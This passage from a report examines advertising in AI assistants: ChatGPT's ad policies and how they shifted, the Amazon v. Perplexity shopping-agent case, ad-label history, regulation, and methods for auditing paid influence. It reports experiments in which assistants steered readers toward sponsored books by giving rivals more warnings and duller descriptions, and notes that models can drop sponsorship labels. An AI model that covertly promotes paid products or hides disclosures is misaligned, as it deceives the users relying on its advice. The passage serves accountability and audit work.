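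Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test how agents respond to these advertisements, but they cite other experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, while a good position or promotional wording could make them more likely to choose it. If real agents behave the same way, an operator loses sales by labelling its advertisements honestly.

The user may not see the label, because the model can leave it out of its answer. The researchers therefore propose that MCP servers mark each paid item in a separate field, with the advertiser's name and the link's destination. The user's app could then show this information directly, whatever the model wrote.

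### Amazon against Perplexity

The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, dates the companies' public dispute over the assistant to November 2025.

When Comet's assistant buys a tent on Amazon, Amazon still makes the sale, but it could lose much of what it earns from a shopper's visit. Amazon sells places in its search results, and its advertising brought in more than $68 billion in 2025. In a hypothetical example, 100 people visit a shopping site and each buys a tent, earning the site $5 per tent after costs. Each also clicks on one sponsored product, at $1.50 a click, and 25 of them add a lantern, earning the site $4 per lantern. The site makes $500 from tents, $150 from advertising and $100 from lanterns. If agents buy the same tents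 but click no ads and add no lanterns, the site loses a third of its profit.

It might lose more than that, since an agent can easily check whether another shop sells the tent for less. The site would also learn less about what people looked at before they bought, information it uses to choose products and sell advertisements. But if agents respond to sponsored placements as strongly as the one in *CAVEAT* did, the site could keep selling them. Advertisers would then have to decide whether an agent's click is worth paying for.

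These losses matter for web advertising as a whole because shopping sites have supplied much of the recent growth in display advertising. If agents took over a large share of shopping, they would threaten a part of the market that AI answers have so far left largely unaffected.

Amazon's lawsuit made a narrower claim, that Comet's assistant violated federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. Amazon won a preliminary injunction (a temporary order) against the assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on August 4. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges treated the assistant as a tool, so the person using Comet is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends pictures of the page to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but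 never connect to Amazon's.

The court also said that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

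The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, so Amazon hasn't lost the lawsuit. The ruling may not protect an agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to Amazon from there. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. But Amazon would be enforcing those rules against its own customers, and banning someone for buying through an agent would cost it the sale as well as the advertising revenue.

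## Will advertisements stay separate from answers?

Nobody has published evidence that advertising influences ChatGPT's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check properly. Since launch, OpenAI has loosened its rules on where ads can appear and what information it uses to choose them. Outsiders can see most of those changes, but they would have much more trouble detecting a change in the answers.

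### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) came out on January 16, about three weeks before the first ads. Its central principle is answer independence, which means that ads don't influence what ChatGPT says and always appear separately with a label. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell users' data to them, and to let people turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads. It said there would always be some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan. OpenAI also says it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

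Some of these promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What only OpenAI can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and separate | What appears on the screen | Very little |
| Users can avoid ads | Whether the settings and paid plans work | Whether cleared data really stops affecting ads |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers | What advertisers' reports contain | Everything else OpenAI shares |
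| Ads don't influence answers | Differences between accounts with and without ads | Training goals, hidden instructions, and changes that affect every account |
| No optimizing for time spent | Almost nothing | The targets OpenAI sets its staff and models |

Even if OpenAI keeps its privacy promise, an advertiser can learn something about the people who click its ads. If the camping shop aims an ad at "parents choosing a first family tent", it can guess that anyone who arrives through that ad has children and is new to camping. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, which should limit how much an advertiser can learn this way.

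### What has changed since launch

In January OpenAI planned to match ads to the current conversation. By the launch on February 9, it was also using past chats and interactions with ads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that advertisers could now use custom audiences, which normally means aiming ads at people on a company's own customer list.

The rules on sensitive subjects have changed more. At launch, OpenAI said that during its test it wouldn't show ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. A spokesperson said such ads would appear only in limited circumstances, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

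OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, allows approved US companies to advertise products such as health insurance, medical tests, mortgages and personal loans. Licensed US lawyers have been able to advertise since August. OpenAI still excludes ads from conversations that reveal grief, a serious illness, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship. Someone comparing mortgages could therefore see a lender's ad, while someone about to lose their home shouldn't. But a person who asks about personal loans may be desperate without saying so.

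The marketing software company SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.69% of those about healthcare, slightly above the average of 25.94% for all subjects. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that these were shopping questions, not conversations about somebody's illness, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its current rules. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the original statement about health in OpenAI's launch announcement, which the company kept when it updated the announcement in August.

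OpenAI has also added formats, including picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. On August 31, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways". In advertising, a native ad is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, so the phrase sounds worrying, but OpenAI may only have meant formats designed for conversation. On September 16, it announced Sponsored Agents, the advertisers' chatbots described earlier.

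*OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that conversations with sponsored agents are labeled and separate from the user's original chat. OpenAI also prohibits ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to mislead people. That rule will be harder to apply to an agent that chats with people inside ChatGPT than to an image ad.

None of these changes breaches answer independence, which requires ChatGPT to give the same answer it would have given if no advertiser had paid. A larger ad, or one based on last month's chats, may be intrusive without changing the answer. If ChatGPT moved the tent shop's tent from third to first in its recommendations because the shop had paid, OpenAI would have broken its promise, even though users couldn't tell from the screen. Sponsored Agents could also cause a breach indirectly, if ChatGPT began giving less complete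 answers that left people with more to ask the agent.

### Why the separation might weaken

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that financial pressure will gradually weaken OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements separate from answers. It cites internal projections, reported by The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Advertising will probably bring in less than $1 billion this year, so OpenAI has a strong reason to seek more advertising revenue. The center also doubts that advertisers will settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's main attraction is personal conversation.

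The e-book experiment suggests that advertisers might instead want assistants to promote their products. An assistant that promoted sponsored books sold 2.3 times as many as one that only placed them first, and an advertiser would pay more for that. The advertising technology company Smartly says a chat format it runs on Meta's platforms produces five times the sales of basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. That figure may overstate the effect, because Smartly sells the format and people who open a chat with a shop are probably already more interested in buying. But if Sponsored Agents work nearly as well, OpenAI could make money from persuasion without changing its own answers, which would relieve some of the pressure to change them.

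Google's search ads are the best precedent, because Google also promised to keep advertising separate. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, told search engines to make paid results clearly distinguishable. It wrote to them again in 2013 because paid results had become harder to tell apart from unpaid ones, citing a survey in which nearly half of searchers didn't distinguish the ads at the top of the page from the other results.

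| Date | How Google marked ads above its results |
|---|---|
| Before late 2013 | A coloured background, which had become paler over time |
| Late 2013 to early 2014 | No background, but a yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
| June 2016 | A green label, the same colour as the web addresses |
| February 2017 | A green outline instead of a solid label |
| May 2019 (phones), January 2020 (computers) | The word "Ad" in black, where unpaid results had a small website icon |
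| October 2022 (phones) | The word "Sponsored" in bold |
| October 2025 | One larger "Sponsored results" heading for the group, with a button to hide the ads |

Search companies had a financial reason to prefer vague labels. In a 2012 experiment by Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist, people clicked about a quarter fewer ads when the label read "Paid Advertisement" instead of "Sponsored link".

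Google's ad labels mostly faded in small steps, each easy to defend, and then became somewhat more noticeable again. But Google didn't start selling places in its unpaid results, so its history is better evidence that ChatGPT's labels will fade than that advertisers will be able to buy places in its answers. Fainter labels could still lead to ads inside the answers. In the study of ad positions described earlier, readers preferred ads after the answer when they were labelled, but inside it when they were not, so the less people notice the label, the more a company gains by moving the ad into the text.

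### What holds OpenAI back?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that people use ChatGPT because they trust it, that they can easily leave, and that subscriptions spare the company from depending on advertisers.

In March OpenAI reported that its ads pilot had no effect on "consumer trust metrics", but it gave no figures. The pilot was also small, and its ads were visible and labelled. People can't lose trust over influence they don't notice, and most readers in the e-book experiment didn't notice it.

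A better reason to expect restraint is that OpenAI would struggle to sell places in its answers secretly. It would have to tell the buyers, and so many companies now advertise in ChatGPT that a secret offer to even a small fraction of them would soon leak. It would be much harder to detect if advertising influenced the answers without anyone selling that influence. Suppose OpenAI chose between two new versions of ChatGPT partly by how much revenue they brought in. It might pick the one whose answers led to more shopping questions, even if no advertiser had asked for that and nobody at OpenAI meant to bias the answers.

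Competition affects OpenAI's decisions. On December 2, 2025, it declared a "code red" and postponed advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the ads 45 days later, so competition delayed them but didn't stop them. Switching to a competitor also becomes less attractive once ChatGPT can draw on a year of someone's chats.

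The argument about subscriptions is strong for now, because advertising brings in so little of OpenAI's revenue. It would weaken if advertising grew as fast as OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect.

### The law on disguised advertising

US law bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 2015, an ad can be deceptive because its format hides that it is an ad, even if every claim in it is true. An unlabelled, paid recommendation in ChatGPT's answer would fit that description well. In its 2013 letters, the FTC also said that a search engine that reads results aloud should say aloud which ones are paid.

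If payments influenced answers, the FTC could also act against OpenAI for deception, because the company has publicly promised that they don't. The FTC would still have to prove the influence, probably with internal documents.

Disclosure rules work less well for generated text when there is no particular sentence to label. Qiu and Mei give the example of supplement makers paying for answers about tiredness to emphasize vitamin deficiencies over lifestyle changes. These answers needn't name a brand. A notice above the whole conversation could disclose the payment, but in the e-book experiment, a similar warning had little effect on people's choices. Qiu and Mei also doubt whether existing US guidance or the EU's Digital Services Act covers influence that builds up over many conversations.

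The United States has no federal statute specifically on advertising in AI assistants. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and several other AI companies to ask about advertising in their chatbots, but the letter creates no new duties. The NYU Stern center suggests building on California's SB 942, but that law covers only AI-generated images, video and audio, not text. It also requires disclosure that AI made the content, not of who paid for it.

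In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undisclosed payments for editorial content and for higher rankings in search results. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so an AI assistant naming one product first in a paragraph could well count as ranking.

The DSA adds duties for the largest services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for ChatGPT's search function. It is less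 clear how the DSA applies when an ad appears below an answer that ChatGPT gave without searching the web.

Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the EU rules. OpenAI must then publish a searchable record of a year's ads, with the advertiser, dates, targeting and number of people reached.

The DSA bans ads targeted with sensitive personal data, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that this ban applies to online platforms, not search engines. The same article of the DSA requires platforms, but not search engines, to label each ad. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform to avoid shielding OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's own output. Labels on ChatGPT's ads in Europe therefore depend mainly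 on consumer law and OpenAI's own policy, while data protection law separately restricts the use of sensitive data.

### Judging advertising by its effect

Qiu and Mei proposed in May 2026 that regulators and researchers treat advertising in assistants as a "commercial intervention". They care less about where an ad appears than about how it changes what the assistant produces:

**commercial influence = chance of recommending a product with the intervention − chance without it**

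For the same user and conversation, if ChatGPT would recommend a certain tent in 30% of answers without payment and 45% with it, the payment's influence is 15 percentage points.

They describe four kinds of influence, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

| Kind of influence | Example for the camping parent |
|---|---|
| Product mention | The assistant names the sponsor's tent |
| Framing | It stresses the drawbacks of renting, which helps the largest tent maker without naming it |
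| Redirection | It suggests looking at a particular shop's website |
| Preference shaping | Over months, it teaches the parent to judge tents by weight, the sponsor's strong point |

Redirection can have a large effect when an agent does the shopping. Suppose only one of two shops stocks the sponsor's tent, and an agent that searches that shop buys the tent 40% of the time. If the agent picks that shop half the time, it buys the tent on 20% of trips. If a payment raises the chance of picking that shop to 90%, the figure rises to 36%, even though the agent compares the shop's tents fairly.

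The same measure covers an assistant that favours its owner's products, or one that an outsider has manipulated with a misleading web page. Qiu and Mei would deal with favouritism through competition law and manipulation through better security, while paid influence should be disclosed.

They argue that an intervention is trustworthy only if it is ethically acceptable and outsiders can identify it and estimate its effect. People must also be able to contest it, for example by opting out or reversing its effects.

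It is hard to establish what the assistant would have said without the intervention. If a company pays for a hidden instruction, an auditor can simply remove it and compare the answers. But if advertising revenue has shaped the model's training, there may be no untouched version of ChatGPT for comparison. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that paid framing can look the same as a model's ordinary biases, and they don't prove that anyone can separate the two. An audit would also have to judge the quality of the advice, because a large effect isn't necessarily harmful. A payment might draw attention to a tent that suits the family better.

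### What an outside audit would have to measure

Because users can turn off ads on ChatGPT's free plan, an auditor could test whether ads affect its answers. The auditor could set up matching accounts, turn off ads in a random half, and ask every account the same questions. To have a good chance of detecting that a brand appears in 30% of one group's answers and 33% of the other's, the auditor would need about 3,800 answers from each group (16 × 0.315 × 0.685 ÷ 0.03²).

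The assistants in the e-book experiment sold books partly by giving other books more warnings and duller descriptions. The auditor would therefore have to compare how ChatGPT describes rival products and which ones it leaves out, as well as count names.

This experiment would miss any bias that affects every account equally. To look for that, researchers could track how often ChatGPT mentions companies before and after they start advertising, and compare the change with that for similar companies that don't advertise. The EU's record of ads should supply the dates. But a company often starts advertising when it launches a product, and news coverage of the launch could also make ChatGPT mention the company more often.

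To rule out subtler influence, auditors would need enough access to OpenAI's systems to see the model's hidden instructions, how OpenAI rewards it in training, and whether advertising revenue affects which version the company releases. EconoTimes reported that ad selection runs on separate software, but that doesn't show whether revenue affected the training of the model that writes the answers. The NYU Stern center wants regulators to require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize advertising and those who align the models with users' interests.

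An audit should also test whether ads stay out of sensitive conversations. If an auditor ran 3,000 test conversations about bereavement and saw no ads, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If 10 million people had such conversations in a week (an invented figure), up to 10,000 of them could see an ad.

OpenAI is developing checks with two outside companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These will assess brand suitability, meaning whether ads appear beside content that could embarrass the advertiser. They aren't designed to detect whether the advertiser influenced the answer. The audits required by the DSA may not detect this either, because they test compliance with that law, and answer independence is OpenAI's own promise. A regulator could address this by asking OpenAI to treat paid influence on answers as a risk it must assess.
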